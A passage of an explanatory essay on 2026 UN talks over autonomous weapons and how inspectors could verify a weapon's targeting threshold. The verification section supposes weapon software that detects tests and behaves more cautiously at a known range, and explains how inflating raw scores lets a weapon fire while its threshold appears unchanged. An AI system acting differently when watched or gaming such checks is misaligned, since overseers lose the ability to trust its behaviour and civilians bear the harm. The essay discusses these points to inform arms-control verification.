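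Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They argue that the laws of war were not designed for machines that make targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Türkiye accepted the September text but rejects it as a step towards a binding treaty.

The Red Cross and the campaigners wanted more than the mandate contains. In August, the UN and the Red Cross appealed for binding rules, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted the warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Three days later the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain, and during the conference it issued another appeal, *Autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC regretted the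 result because it sets no date for the ban it had proposed on machines that target people. Stop Killer Robots objected to the delay for the same reason.

Stop Killer Robots also wants legal reviews and testing to be mandatory. In *Box IV* (2026), it asked negotiators to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations", which implied that the measures listed after it were optional. The deletion would have turned testing from good practice into a legal requirement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the September text omitted some of the progress made but was sufficient to start negotiations.

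Drafting the instrument before deciding its legal force means that states that would refuse to negotiate a treaty will still help write the text, and some may come to accept it. But they may also weaken the text and then refuse to be bound by it. Austria's account of the last week in September suggests that this could easily happen.

The states that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after talks there disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out some of the states most likely to build them in large numbers, though it could still influence what their allies buy and what companies are willing to sell.

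### Checking another state's weapon

The December draft had no provision for inspections. It encouraged states to share how they conduct legal reviews, as far as national security and commercial secrecy allowed, and expected each state to investigate its own incidents. Türkiye said before the report was adopted that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. Without access to either, outsiders would find it very hard to check whether a weapon met a certainty threshold.

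Inspectors can count missiles and measure launchers, but a threshold is harder to verify because it is a number in a settings file, which its owner can change across a whole fleet minutes after the inspectors leave. Cryptography could help with part of this problem. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. A state could deposit the fingerprint of its approved software, including the lowest permitted value of *c*, and inspectors could compare it with fingerprints taken from randomly chosen weapons without reading the code. But the state could program a weapon to report the old fingerprint while running different software. To prevent this, inspectors would need a chip they trusted inside the weapon, and the state would reasonably suspect that the chip was being used to spy on it.

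Verifying a weapon's threshold proves little unless someone also checks the probabilities that the software compares with it. Suppose a weapon with a 99% threshold gives a man a 95% probability of being a combatant, so it holds fire. Under the softmax formula, this means the raw score for "combatant" is about 3 higher than the score for the alternative. If the engineers double every raw score, the difference becomes about 6 and the probability rises to 99.8%. The weapon now fires at the same man on the same evidence, although its threshold is still 99%.

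Inspectors could instead test how the weapon behaves without examining its internal workings. They would show it actors, vehicles and decoys, and record what it tried to attack. This would catch inflated scores, but inspectors would need thousands of trials to confirm a low error rate, and the tests would show a possible enemy which disguises work against the weapon. The software might also detect that it was being tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A weapon could similarly become more cautious at a known test range.

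Results in the field would be harder to fake. Suppose a state declares that no more than 1% of its weapons' attacks are wrongful. If that is true and the errors are independent, the chance of five or more wrongful attacks in 100 is at most about 0.3%. Investigators who found five would have strong evidence against the declaration without needing to inspect the code. Wrongful attacks are what matter to civilians, and this approach would count them whether the fault lay in the threshold, the scores or the map. But the investigators would need a complete list of attacks and a reliable account of who died in each. Outsiders usually hear about the strikes that killed civilians and seldom about the rest, so they could not calculate a rate.

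Captured weapons may provide the best evidence in practice. Code was part of the evidence after the Zaporizhzhia strike, and analyzing the code in an intact drone might reveal its threshold, unless the builder had encrypted or erased the code. Such evidence is available only after the weapon is in use. It usually comes from an enemy with an interest in the result, so a neutral laboratory would need to repeat the analysis.

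States would therefore mostly have to trust each other to follow a treaty that depended on a particular value of *c*. Restrictions on features that outsiders can observe would be easier to check. For example, a sentry gun bolted to a ship can't patrol a town, and a small fuel tank limits how long a drone can search. A ban on target profiles that represent people would also be easier to check than an error rate, because a single captured weapon with such a profile could prove a violation. However, a forbidden profile can still be added later through software, so even this check would not be conclusive.

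States sometimes accept rules that nobody can inspect. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections, and armies have not adopted such lasers as a regular weapon. That rule was probably easier to keep because the lasers, unlike autonomous weapons, were of limited military use. Allies are better placed to start checking thresholds because they already share intelligence and fight together, and each has a strong interest in knowing whether the other's machines will recognise its soldiers. They could watch one another's tests, agree on how to measure error rates, and publish the method but not the results.
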